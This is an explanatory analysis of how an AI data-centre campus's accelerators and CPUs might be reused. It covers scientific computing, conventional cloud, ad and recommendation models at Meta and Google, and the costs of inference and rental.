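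Scientific computing was once a natural alternative use for data center GPUs, but some of the newest AI chips are much worse at it. Simulations of fluids, materials and nuclear reactors generally need double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits. AI can often use 8 bits or fewer, and chip designers have favored AI workloads. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a peak of 40 trillion double-precision operations a second for Nvidia's B200 and 1.3 trillion for the later B300, the accelerator in GB300 racks. The 84,000 accelerators on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus would have about 3 percent of the double-precision capacity of the same number of B200s.

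Software can imitate double precision by combining many low-precision multiplications. When Świrydowicz and colleagues tested this on a GB300, the better of two methods matched the B200's ordinary double-precision speed only for matrices of at least 8,192 rows and columns. It also needed 100 to 120 gigabytes of memory for one large multiplication that normally takes 37.5. They estimate that the technique suits less than 10 percent of scientific computing, because most programs do something other than multiply large, dense matrices.

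*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues the opposite, that science no longer needs double-precision hardware, and notes that Nvidia now advertises emulated double-precision performance for its Rubin chips. Świrydowicz and her co-authors work for AMD, Nvidia's main rival, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. But they apply the same criticism to AMD's own MI455X, and their evidence on what scientific programs compute is more relevant to a data center owner looking for customers.

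### The CPUs inside an AI rack

AI racks also contain CPUs, which load data and send instructions to the accelerators. Nvidia's specification for the GB300 NVL72 lists 36 Grace CPUs with 72 cores each, or one CPU for every two accelerators. That makes 2,592 cores per rack and about three million on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus.

These CPUs run Linux and ordinary server software, so an owner with idle accelerators could in principle rent out the CPUs as conventional virtual machines. Some software would need the same changes as for Nvidia's Vera, because these CPUs, like Vera, use the Arm instruction set. But Arm is already established in the cloud. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft runs its own Arm-based Cobalt processors alongside Intel and AMD processors.

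When the accelerators are busy, the owner can rent out only the CPU time their workloads don't use. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) describes this "harvesting" as a viable way to make better use of server CPUs, provided there is useful work to run on the same machine.

The income would be modest. The Amazon and Azure prices in the analytics papers work out to 4 or 5 cents an hour for each virtual processor. At 4 cents per core, a fully rented rack would bring in about $900,000 a year, but large customers get discounts and clouds always have some unrented capacity. If the owner rented out 60 percent of the cores at 40 percent of the list price, a $4 million rack would earn about $220,000 a year, or 5 percent of its purchase price, before electricity and staff costs.

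### How AI raises demand for ordinary servers

Jassy's and Nadella's remarks about their cloud customers suggest that AI and conventional computing are also complements. Nadella told Patel that agents, AI systems that do tasks on their own, would add to conventional demand because each one needs a computer to work on. Companies that build agents were already renting Windows 365, Microsoft's cloud PC, for them. In *Today's AI buildout is just a supercharged Cloud 2.0* (Albergotti, 2025), the journalist Reed Albergotti called Nadella's case the best argument he had heard that the buildout might be sustainable.

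An AI agent alternates between the model, which runs on a GPU, and tools such as web searches and code, which mostly run on CPUs. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found that tools took up to 88 percent of the total time in tool-heavy tasks. The CPUs' share of the cost can't be inferred from this figure, because a CPU costs much less per hour than a GPU and the GPU can serve other users while a tool runs.

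By mid-2026, the extra demand was showing up in the server CPU market. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, attributed the surge to agents. Lee (2026), in *AI shift to inference boosts CPU server demand across the supply chain*, attributed it to the move from training to inference. Hsiao (2026), in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*, reported that Chinese cloud companies faced pressure to sign long-term supply contracts.

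In October, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had failed to meet demand in the third quarter, even though its data center revenue grew at the fastest rate in 15 years. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* that supply problems were partly to blame, including low manufacturing yields and a shortage of packaging materials. An executive at a company that installs Intel systems for businesses told Martin he had seen no shortage of chips. He suspected that manufacturers reserve enough chips for ordinary customers, while hyperscalers take whatever they can get.

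The same executive said that agents are creating a need for one CPU per GPU. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has half as many CPUs as GPUs, so it would need another 42,000 CPUs to reach one per GPU.

Hyperscalers' spending on general servers is harder to establish because their accounts usually combine it with spending on accelerators. Alphabet's 65 percent for servers and networking, for example, covers both. In Microsoft's Fairwater design, the CPU and storage building draws about 14 percent of the power used by it and its GPU building together. That gives a rough physical indication of the split, but the split in spending could be quite different.

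This demand makes CPU servers a safer purchase but gives owners of accelerators little protection, because agents use both. Demand for CPUs and accelerators would hold up if models stopped improving but customers kept using today's agents, and would fall if customers gave up on agents.

### How much depends on the site and how much on the chips

For conventional cloud, most of the campus's fallback value is in the facility and power infrastructure, which make up about a third of its cost. Ordinary servers could use both, within the limits on cooling and rack density, but the owner would have to buy those servers. The accelerator racks make up another 57 percent of the cost, and websites, business applications and transaction databases could use little of them except the host CPUs.

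Analytics and vector search are the main exceptions, and some of that work does run on the chips. Cheap idle GPUs would attract more of it, but only from customers whose data fits in GPU memory or whose software can divide the work well. Storage should be the easiest of the campus's other equipment to reuse, since databases and backups need it whatever chip does the computing.

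## Using AI chips for recommendations and advertising

Serving an online shop's order page involves almost no work suited to a GPU unless the page also shows recommended products. Accelerators are good at the arithmetic used to rank those products, and Meta and Google already use them in large numbers to rank posts, videos and ads. Meta's ad revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 27 percent from a year earlier. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in the *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that this core business could profitably use much more computing than it had.

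A few years ago, GPUs were much less useful for recommendations and advertising. The models' design has since changed, so AI chips now suit recommendations better than they suit most conventional cloud software.

### How an ad reaches a feed

Suppose someone opens Instagram and the app has room for an ad after the third post. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), an ads system has to retrieve and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds, and it processes millions of candidates a second. The most accurate models are too slow to score every available ad, so the system narrows the choice in steps:

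1. Retrieval: a fast, rough model picks out the ads that might suit this person.
2. Early ranking: a small model scores those ads and keeps perhaps a few hundred.
3. Final ranking: a larger model estimates how likely the person is to click on each remaining ad, and to buy something afterwards.
4. Auction: the system multiplies each probability by the advertiser's bid and shows the ad with the highest result. (Real auctions also take account of an ad's quality.)

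Say a shoe company bids $40 for each sale, and the model predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance that this person will buy, so showing the ad is worth 4 cents. A game company bids $5 for each installation, with a predicted chance of 1 in 100, so its ad is worth 5 cents and wins. If the true chance of an installation is 1 in 200, the game ad is worth only 2.5 cents, and Meta loses 1.5 cents by showing it instead of the shoe ad. Such errors add up because Meta's ads ranker serves trillions of requests a day, according to *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers.

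A request for the next video goes through much the same steps without the auction. The final model predicts likes, comments and completed views, and the system ranks the videos by those predictions.

*When KV Meets Embeddings* (Yu, Han and Zhou, 2026) gives 30 to 50 milliseconds as the usual industry limit for answering 99 percent of requests. Because of this limit, companies can train a much larger recommender than they can run fast enough to serve someone who is scrolling.

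### Embedding tables and the shortage of memory

Neural networks compute with numbers, but the size of a user ID such as 48,213,907 carries no useful information. Recommenders therefore keep embedding tables, which have one row for each user, video, advertiser or search term. Each row is a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers so that items that attract similar people have similar embeddings.

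These tables can be enormous. *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, by Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta (2024), gives the example of a table with 10 billion rows of 512 numbers, which takes up about 20 terabytes at 4 bytes per number. A common training method stores two more values for every number, for a total of about 60 terabytes. One of Van Nieuwerburgh's racks has 72 accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or about 21 terabytes in total, so the table alone would nearly fill one rack, and training it this way would take three. Zhai and colleagues moved the extra values to the CPUs' memory and changed how those values were stored, which reduced the GPU memory required to about 10 terabytes.

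Looking up an embedding row takes very little arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 can do 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 8 trillion bytes a second from its memory, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta and the chipmaker AMD. To use its full arithmetic capacity, the chip must do about 280 operations for every byte it reads. Adding embedding rows together takes one addition per two-byte number, or half an operation per byte. At that rate, the chip would use less than 0.2 percent of its arithmetic capacity even if its memory ran at full speed, which scattered lookups usually don't achieve.

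For about a decade, most large recommenders were deep learning recommendation models (DLRMs), which combined big embedding tables with a fairly small neural network. Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed did little to speed up operations on the tables. The tables were also too big for one chip, so chips had to exchange rows at every training step. Zhang and colleagues add that DLRMs use matrices of many irregular sizes, whereas language models are more uniform and easier to optimize.

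More computing also did little to improve Meta's deep learning recommendation models (DLRMs). When Zhai and colleagues enlarged the models, their quality stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. An owner with thousands of idle GPUs could have trained larger ones, but the recommendations would hardly have been better.

### Treating a person's history like a text

Engineers improved DLRMs mainly by inventing useful inputs, such as how often a person had recently clicked on travel videos. A production model could have thousands of these inputs. Zhai and colleagues replaced most of them with the raw, ordered history of what the person did, such as watching one video to the end, skipping another, and sharing a post. Their "generative recommender" predicts the next action using a design related to the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. To rank a new video,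 the system adds it to the end of the history and predicts what the person would do with it.

The transformer compares each event in the history with the earlier ones. For 8,192 events, that is about 34 million comparisons in each layer, and the chip does them as large matrix multiplications, which accelerators are built for. The model still uses embedding tables, but much more of the work is now arithmetic.

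Two changes made the design practical. Older training methods treated every video shown to a person as a separate example and processed the person's history again each time. The new method goes through the history once and makes a prediction at every step, which reduces the computation by a factor that grows with the length of the history. The live model also processes a person's history once for a whole batch of candidates. With this change and a faster form of attention (the comparison step), a model 285 times as complex as Meta's DLRM handled 1.5 to 3 times as many requests on similar hardware.

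In live tests on a large platform, the new ranking model raised the main engagement measure by 12.4 percent, the paper's headline figure, and the main consumption measure by 4.4 percent.

### The scaling relation

Zhai and colleagues also found that the new models kept improving as they added computing. Their measure is normalized entropy (NE), which compares the model's prediction error with that of a simple guess. The guess gives everyone the average probability, for example 2 percent if people click on 2 percent of the videos they see. A model no better than the guess scores 1, and lower is better. For ranking, they fitted this relation:

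NE = 0.549 − 0.0053 ln C

C is the computing used for training each day, in petaFLOPs (units of 10<sup>15</sup> operations), and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Training computing per day | Predicted NE | Extra computing for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 petaFLOPs | 0.500 | |
| 100,000 petaFLOPs | 0.488 | 90,000 petaFLOPs |
| 1,000,000 petaFLOPs | 0.476 | 900,000 petaFLOPs |

Every tenfold increase in compute lowers NE by about 0.012. Zhai and colleagues say that a drop of 0.001 generally improves the platform's main metrics by about 0.5 percent, so a tenfold increase might improve them by around 6 percent if the gains stayed in proportion. The gains are predictable, but the second step in the table takes ten times as much compute as the first for the same improvement.

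The relation for retrieval has the same form. The share of cases in which the right item is among the first 100 candidates rises by about 4.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

The largest model Zhai and colleagues tested used about as much computing in a year as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the 2020 language model, which is very little by current standards. If the 84,000 accelerators on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus matched the B200's peak speed and achieved a quarter of it in practice, they could do about 4 billion petaFLOPs a day, some 4,000 times the tested model's daily average. The formula can be extrapolated to that scale, but Zhai and colleagues have no measurements near it.

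### How Meta gets around the time limit

Meta's largest ads model is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) says that GEM trains on several thousand of the latest GPUs, and that the computing used to train it grew fourfold in 12 months. Running GEM for every ad request would be slow and expensive, so Meta uses it mainly to improve other models. Meta (2025) says that it transfers what GEM has learned to all of its ads models.

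The standard way to do this is distillation, which trains a small model to match a large one's predictions. The predictions contain more information than the record of clicks. If a person ignores two ads, the record is the same for both. The large model might estimate that the person had a 3 percent chance of clicking on one and a 0.1 percent chance for the other, and the small model can learn from the difference.

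Xiong and colleagues describe a second method, in which a large "upstream" model condenses a person's long history into 2,048 numbers in advance. Meta runs this model on a separate cluster of H100s, usually after the person buys something or takes another action that advertisers value. When the person next opens the app, the live ranker looks up these numbers and combines them with the latest activity. The upstream model does more than 45 times as much computing on the history as the live ranker, and Meta found no measurable increase in delay for the slowest requests.

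Only part of an upstream model's improvement carries over to the live ranker. In one test, a better upstream model reduced its own normalized entropy (NE) by 0.14 percent but the live ranker's by only 0.07 percent. The upstream model's input doesn't include which ads the person will see, so it has to produce a general summary.

This arrangement should make remote AI campuses more useful for advertising. A site 2,000 kilometers away adds about 20 milliseconds to a round trip, which would use up much of the 30 to 50 milliseconds available to a live ranker. The delay hardly affects a model that prepares its summaries in advance or one that trains other models.

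Meta has since begun to run larger models live as well. Meta (2026) introduced an Adaptive Ranking Model in March, which it says brings models of language-model scale to live ads ranking while controlling delay and cost. Three other projects change the steps that an ad goes through:

- Lattice is a common design that lets Meta replace many specialized ads models with fewer, larger ones. By October 2025, Meta had eliminated about 100 models since introducing it in 2023, and expected to consolidate another 200.
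- Andromeda handles retrieval. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta merged it with early ranking.
- The Generative Recommender, which Meta introduced in the second quarter of 2026, uses language models to predict the best ad for a person instead of scoring every possible ad separately.

### The gains Meta reports

Most of Meta's published results are increases in conversions, which are purchases, app installations or other actions an advertiser wants. The first row of the table comes from BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions*, the LLaTTE row from Xiong and colleagues, and the other rows from Meta's earnings calls.

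| Date | Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | GEM | About 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed |
| Q3 2025 | Lattice for app ads | Nearly 3% more conversions for those ads |
| Q3 2025 | New live ranking model with more computing and data | Over 2% more conversions on Instagram, in tests |
| Q3 2025 | Andromeda merged with early ranking | 14% higher "ads quality" on Facebook |
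| January 2026 | LLaTTE | 4.3% more conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels |
| Q2 2026 | Language models that interpret people's preferences | 1% more app conversions on Instagram, in early pilots |
| Q2 2026 | User understanding models, GEM and sequence learning combined | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |

These are good results for a mature business, and the second-quarter 2026 figures are the largest for clicks or conversions. Meta can measure such results well because it can show one group of users the new system and another group the old one.

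The table is still a poor guide to what extra chips would earn. Meta rarely says what it compared a new model with, how long a test ran or how much computing the improvement took. The gains may overlap, so adding them up could overstate the total. "Ads quality" is Meta's own measure. A conversion lift also doesn't show whether people bought more in total or just bought from a different advertiser.

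An increase in conversions raises Meta's revenue by a much smaller percentage. Xiong and colleagues put the business impact of LLaTTE's 4.3 percent lift in conversions at "hundreds of millions of dollars" a year. Meta's ad revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $238 billion a year, so even $900 million would be less than 0.4 percent of it. The lift covers only part of Meta's advertising, and an advertiser with a fixed monthly budget may get the extra sales without paying Meta more.

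Revenue growth has other causes too. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta showed 14 percent more ads and charged 12 percent more per ad, which together account for the 27 percent growth. Susan Li attributed the higher prices to better ad performance, a stronger economy and exchange rates. The number of ads rose because of more users, more time on the apps and changes in how often Meta shows ads. Better video recommendations probably increased the time spent, so AI contributed to both numbers, but neither measures its effect alone.

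Ad revenue had grown almost as fast, by 26 percent, in the third quarter of 2025, so a large increase in GEM's computing coincided with roughly steady growth. The added computing may still have been worthwhile, because growth might have slowed without it, and 27 percent growth adds more revenue when the business is larger.

None of the reported gains is net of the cost of the chips. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose 26 percent, to $64.6 billion, while operating income fell 37 percent and the operating margin dropped from 40 to 20 percent. Much of Meta's spending has nothing to do with ads, so these figures can't show whether GEM pays for itself, but they do show that a company's profits can fall even when its test results are impressive.

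### How well the chips fit the new models

An owner could use the same accelerators for language models and recommendations. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta trains recommenders on tens of thousands of AMD MI350X GPUs and has also trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000 of them. Across a set of Meta's recommenders, the MI350X trained at 101 percent of the B200's speed.

Meta did a lot of work to reach that speed. Its optimizations made training up to 1.5 times as fast as it was when the software was moved directly from Nvidia's chips to AMD's. Engineers used the AMD chip's larger memory to process more examples at once, and AI agents rewrote some of the code. Switching workloads on the same chip avoids part of this effort, but the recommender still needs software suited to its unusual matrix sizes and lookups.

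Meta says it recently doubled GEM's training efficiency, and the model now uses 20 to 25 percent of its GPUs' theoretical arithmetic capacity. Large language models often reach around 40 percent. A chip moved from training language models to training GEM might therefore do a little over half as much useful arithmetic per hour, though that arithmetic could still be worth more if it increased ad sales.

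Because each GPU does twice as much useful work, Meta could supply four times the computing for GEM with only twice the hardware capacity. Even 5,000 GPUs would be 6 percent of the accelerators on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus.

In live recommenders, two kinds of data compete for GPU memory: frequently used embedding rows and saved calculations from people's histories, known as the key-value (KV) cache. Language models don't have this problem. In tests by Yu and colleagues, fetching embeddings took more than half the total time for a history of 15,000 events with 25 embedding tables. The best share of memory for embeddings ranged from about 20 to 55 percent, depending on the workload. Their software adjusts the share continuously, and it cut the delay for the slowest requests by 24 to 38 percent compared with the best fixed setting.

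The tables usually sit in CPU memory, spread over many servers. An owner switching an AI data hall to recommendations would need to check that memory and the links to it, as well as the GPUs.

The newest chips' speed at very low precision may also go partly unused. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, by Ding, Course and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes a system that keeps most operations at 16 bits for stability, uses 8 bits for the largest matrix multiplications and uses 4 bits only for moving embeddings.

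### Google's many small models

In *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025), Google describes in detail how it trains ads models on its own chips, called TPUs. Google built support for recommenders into these chips, which have one type of core for matrix multiplication and another, called SparseCore, for embedding lookups. Meta also has its own accelerators, called MTIA, but Zhang and colleagues describe how it trains many of its recommenders on general-purpose GPUs and adapts the models to suit them.

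Google trains thousands of ads models a year, each on few chips. It first trains a new model on months of past data, typically using 64 to 256 TPUs for a couple of days. It then updates the model with new clicks and searches, which takes only 1 to 4 chips.

The second phase often runs short of memory. The tables can take up terabytes, and the TPU generations that Kurian and colleagues describe have at most 32 gibibytes each. A group of 256 chips can hold the tables, but four chips often can't, so Google moves the tables to ordinary servers. This can slow training considerably.

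Ordinary servers also prepare the data. Turning a search query into numbers involves a lot of text matching, which runs badly on accelerators. CPU use for this work can rise 100-fold within hours. Google reduces the load by saving results that several models need. Together, its improvements raised training performance by 116 percent but cut costs by only 18 percent, perhaps partly because CPUs and other supporting equipment account for a significant share of the cost.

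So Google's ads training would fit on an AI campus, but it would run as thousands of small jobs that need a lot of CPU capacity. The expensive network that lets tens of thousands of accelerators work on one model would go mostly unused. Kurian and colleagues cover only training, and running the models live presumably takes many more chips.

### When Meta's Reels chips trained language models

Meta has already moved chips between these uses in the opposite direction. In an April 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said Meta had ordered so many H100s in 2022 because its short-video format, Reels, was behind TikTok and the company was short of GPUs to train its recommendation models. Meta had mostly ranked posts from people and pages a user followed, which meant choosing among thousands of candidates. Recommending videos from accounts the user didn't follow raised that number to hundreds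 of millions.

Zuckerberg said he never wanted to be in that position again. He decided to order enough GPUs for Reels and the feed, then double the order in case Meta needed them for something it couldn't foresee. He expected that use to involve training large models, though probably for recommendations. Demand for language models took off soon afterwards, and Meta had chips ready for its own Llama models.

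This is a real example of the same type of chip serving both purposes. But Zuckerberg told this flattering story after the bet had succeeded, when H100s were so scarce that almost any large order looked wise.

Moving chips the other way, from language models to recommenders, would be harder for commercial reasons. In 2023, language models could use practically every GPU that Meta had to spare. If demand for language models fell, recommenders would have to use far more chips than they ever have.

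### Where the gains flatten

LLaTTE's results suggest that the improvements are already much smaller than Zhai and colleagues' 2024 formula implies. In that formula, ten times as much computing lowers NE by about 2.5 percent. Xiong and colleagues found that ten times as much computing in the upstream model lowered its NE by only about 0.1 percent. With half of that reaching the live ranker, the final gain would be about 0.05 percent.

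The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Zhai and colleagues enlarged an entire new model for engagement with content, whereas Xiong and colleagues enlarged one part of an ads system that was already very good. But a company with spare GPUs today would start from a similarly good system. Meta considers a reduction of 0.02 percent large enough to affect revenue measurably, so 0.05 percent is worth having, though it is a modest gain from a tenfold increase.

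Better data can replace some of the computing. Xiong and colleagues tested models with one and four layers, first with only the ID numbers of ads and posts, and then with descriptions of their content as well. These are their NE scores relative to the one-layer model with descriptions, where lower is better:

| Input | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| ID numbers only | +0.06% | −0.01% |
| ID numbers and content descriptions | 0 | −0.118% |

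The one-layer model with descriptions did almost as well as the four-layer model without them. The larger model gained more from the descriptions, so the two improvements work best together.

The descriptions come partly from Meta's Llama language models, and generating them is a separate workload for AI chips. Meta says that a language model now processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram, so this workload grows with the number of posts.

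Recommenders have plenty of data on people's past behavior, but purchases are a much rarer part of it. Zhai and colleagues estimated in a 2024 presentation that recommenders generate 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens (units of data) a day, compared with the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. When Xiong and colleagues filled a 1,000-event history with only conversions, the model did worse than with an equal mix of conversions and ad views, because the history then included older purchases that no longer reflected what the person wanted.

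The shape of a model matters too. One wide, shallow version of LLaTTE used 3.6 times as much computing as a balanced version but improved by only 0.08 percent, against 0.14 percent for the balanced one.

Ding and colleagues provide the clearest measure of how much design contributes. Their model, ULTRA-HSTU, which succeeds Zhai and colleagues' design, combines each item and the person's response into one entry. This halves the length of the history and cuts comparisons to a quarter. The model also compares each event with only a limited set of others, so the work grows in proportion to the history's length, not its square. For the same added computing, its quality improved more than 5 times as much as the older design's in training, and 21 times as much when running live.

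Meta trained ULTRA-HSTU on several hundred H100s and says it raised consumption and engagement by 4 to 8 percent, though the company's "topline" metrics rose by only 0.217 percent. Efficiency gains like ULTRA-HSTU's make each GPU more valuable for recommendations, but also mean that a few hundred GPUs can do what once would have taken thousands.

According to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*, a redesign of Meta's GEM model in the third quarter of 2025 doubled the benefit of scaling it up by a given amount.

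*TransX Technical Report* (2026) divides a recommender's computing into the part that reads a person's history and the part that compares it with each candidate, and tracks how much of that history the live model can use. It also examines how the best division changes with the amount of feedback available for training. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta reported only the combined effect of several changes to its models, a 15.7 percent increase in conversions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase more GPUs alone would have produced.

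## Serving existing demand for AI models and renting capacity out

Meta's largest ads model trains on several thousand GPUs, while Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has 84,000 accelerators. Answering requests to AI models, either for the owner's customers or for a company that rents the capacity, could keep far more of them busy than ad training would. This fallback needs less physical work than any other because the racks, cooling and power supply could stay as they are. Its value depends mostly on how many people would still be paying for AI.

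### How a chip answers a request

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. It answers a request in two phases.

In the prefill phase, the model can process all of the prompt's tokens at once, in large matrix multiplications like those used in training, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast this phase runs. In the decoding phase, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token, so memory speed limits decoding.

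A model with 50 billion parameters of 2 bytes each takes up 100 gigabytes. It would fit on a hypothetical chip with the B200's speeds (2,250 trillion operations and 8 trillion bytes read per second) and the 288 gigabytes of memory in a GB300 accelerator. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so at full speed the chip could read a 4,000-token prompt in 0.18 seconds. Writing a 500-token answer would take more than six seconds, and the arithmetic units would be idle for over 99 percent of that time.

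Operators reduce this waste by serving many conversations together, so one pass through the parameters produces a token for each. But each conversation needs its own key-value (KV) cache, the same kind of saved calculations that Meta's recommenders keep. If the cache takes 0.32 megabytes per token, an 8,000-token conversation needs about 2.6 gigabytes, and the chip has room for 73 such conversations.

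| | One conversation | 73 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Memory read for each new token | 103 GB | 287 GB |
| Time for each new token | 13 ms | 36 ms |
| Tokens per second for each user | 78 | 28 |
| Tokens per second for the whole chip | 78 | about 2,000 |
| Share of arithmetic capacity used | 0.3% | 9% |

Real systems have other overheads, and many models use only some of their parameters for each token, but even a full chip uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity while decoding. Training needs that capacity, so the owner of a converted training cluster has paid for a lot of arithmetic capacity that decoding can't use. Extra memory would be more useful for decoding.

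### What happens to the training network

Racks training the same model have to exchange updates constantly, but copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other. A model with a trillion 1-byte parameters takes up 1 terabyte, and a GB300 rack has about 21 terabytes of accelerator memory. The campus could therefore run 1,170 copies, one in each rack, with plenty of room for caches.

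The links inside each rack would stay busy because a large model is spread over many chips, but the links between racks would carry much less traffic. If each chip generated 2,000 tokens per second, a rack would send less than a megabyte of text per second. One of the 800-gigabit links at Microsoft's Fairwater site can carry 100,000 megabytes per second.

Operators can use some of the network's speed by running prefill and decoding on different machines, because the prefill machine then has to send its KV cache to the decoding machine. For a 4,000-token prompt, the cache is about 1.3 gigabytes, which would take 13 milliseconds to send over a Fairwater link.

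The financial loss from the idle network is limited. The network between racks, the storage and the other hardware outside the racks cost about $0.9 billion, or 11 percent of the campus's cost, and inference would still use some of this hardware. A hall without backup power is a bigger problem, because customers notice an outage immediately.

### Training clusters compared with inference clusters

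In *Splitwise* (2024), Pratyush Patel, Esha Choukse and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft estimated the benefit of running the two phases, prefill and decoding, on separate machines. They measured A100s and H100s, then simulated clusters divided this way. Their best designs handled up to 1.4 times as much work as a conventional cluster at 20 percent lower cost, which is 1.75 times as much work per dollar. Another design handled up to 2.35 times as much for the same cost and power.

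A converted training cluster resembles the conventional cluster because it uses one type of chip for both phases. Its owner could also run the phases on separate machines, but couldn't recover the money spent on arithmetic capacity that decoding leaves idle. These results are best cases from chips that are now several generations old, so they are only a rough guide to the penalty on a GB300.

The penalty hasn't kept companies from serving models on chips designed with training in mind. Amazon (2026) announced in its first-quarter results that Anthropic would both train and run its models on up to five gigawatts of capacity from Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), Jassy said in October that inference made up "well over" half of the AI revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division.

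The penalty would matter more in a glut of chips. Customers rent whatever is available during a shortage, but when chips are plentiful, the operator with the lowest cost per token sets the price. That operator could be a company with chips designed for inference, such as the Maia 300, which Microsoft introduced in October.

### Orders and shortages in October 2026

Demand for cloud computing was very strong when the three largest cloud companies reported their third-quarter results. Amazon (2026) said AWS grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed revenue for its Azure cloud business in dollars for the first time. The Google figures in the table come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

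| Business | Third-quarter revenue | Growth over a year | Added revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $13.0 billion |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | $10.8 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $15.6 billion |

Not all of this is AI, since the three also sell conventional cloud services and Google Cloud includes office software. But Xinhua attributes Google's growth to businesses' demand for AI infrastructure and services. Google Cloud's operating income also tripled, to $11.1 billion, so it wasn't growing by selling at a loss. However, Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports record quarterly capex of $51.4 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Operating income spreads the cost of a chip over its accounting life, so a mistaken purchase this year would reduce profits for several years.

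Customers have also signed contracts for much more than the companies have delivered. In Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, this backlog was $677 billion, up 73 percent in a year. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call, reports that AWS's backlog had reached $578 billion and was growing at a triple-digit rate. AWS's backlog equals about three years of its revenue at the current rate.

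Supply was the main limit on sales. In July, Jassy told investors that Amazon would not have enough capacity in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either, even with $220 billion of capital spending (Fortune, 2026). *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by October he said AWS's capacity was booked for the rest of the year and most of the next. AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, and customers were taking them almost as quickly. At that pace, AWS could fill Van Nieuwerburgh's campus in two weeks. Microsoft's cloud grew even though some of its outside capacity suppliers delivered late.

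An owner who needed new tenants in late 2026 would therefore have had little trouble finding them. How well the backlogs would hold up in a slump depends on who signed the contracts. OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts of AWS's Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. Together with the Anthropic agreement, that comes to as much as seven gigawatts, compared with the 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity that Amazon added for AWS in all of 2025.

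Microsoft's backlog is broader in that it covers many products and customers of all sizes, according to its finance chief, Amy Hood, quoted in CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* on the October 2025 results. The backlog was $392 billion then and has since grown by $285 billion. It includes office software contracts, which would not put idle accelerators to use.

Nadella has been openly skeptical of relying on a few AI companies. In October 2026, he told analysts that having "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" could produce a few good quarters but was "not a business" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He prefers to build up many business customers over a decade. Microsoft let some of the largest AI contracts go to competitors, so he has a reason to make them sound unattractive, but dependence on a few customers is a real weakness in a backlog.

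### The price of an accelerator-hour

To judge whether renting out capacity would pay, an owner has to compare the rent with both the full cost of owning and running the campus and the running cost alone. Only the running cost matters once the owner has paid for the campus.

At Epoch AI's rates, the capital cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus is about $1.7 billion a year (24 percent of the $5.6 billion for equipment and 13 percent of the $2.6 billion for everything else). Its 84,000 accelerators provide 736 million accelerator-hours a year, so the capital cost is about $2.29 per accelerator-hour. Electricity at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 17 cents.

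| | Cost per rented hour |
|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.17 |
| Full cost, every hour rented | $2.45 |
| Full cost, 70 percent of hours rented | about $3.40 |

Staff and repairs would add to all three. Rents could fall very far in a slump because the running cost is so far below the full cost. An owner renting out a chip for 50 cents an hour loses most of the investment but is still better off than if the chip were switched off.

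An older chip's rental value depends on how much work it does per hour compared with newer chips. An A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, has about a seventh of the B200's arithmetic speed but a quarter of its memory speed. If a B200 rented for $2.45 an hour, an A100 would be worth about 34 cents an hour for prefill, which is limited by arithmetic speed, and 61 cents for decoding, which is limited by memory speed. Older accelerators are therefore better suited to decoding.

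Actual prices have been much higher than that. An Azure machine with a single A100 had a list price of $3.67 an hour, according to the research on database queries. List prices include the rest of the machine and the cloud company's profit, and large customers pay less. Even so, a chip this old can only rent for that much if customers can't easily get a newer one or don't want to move their software.

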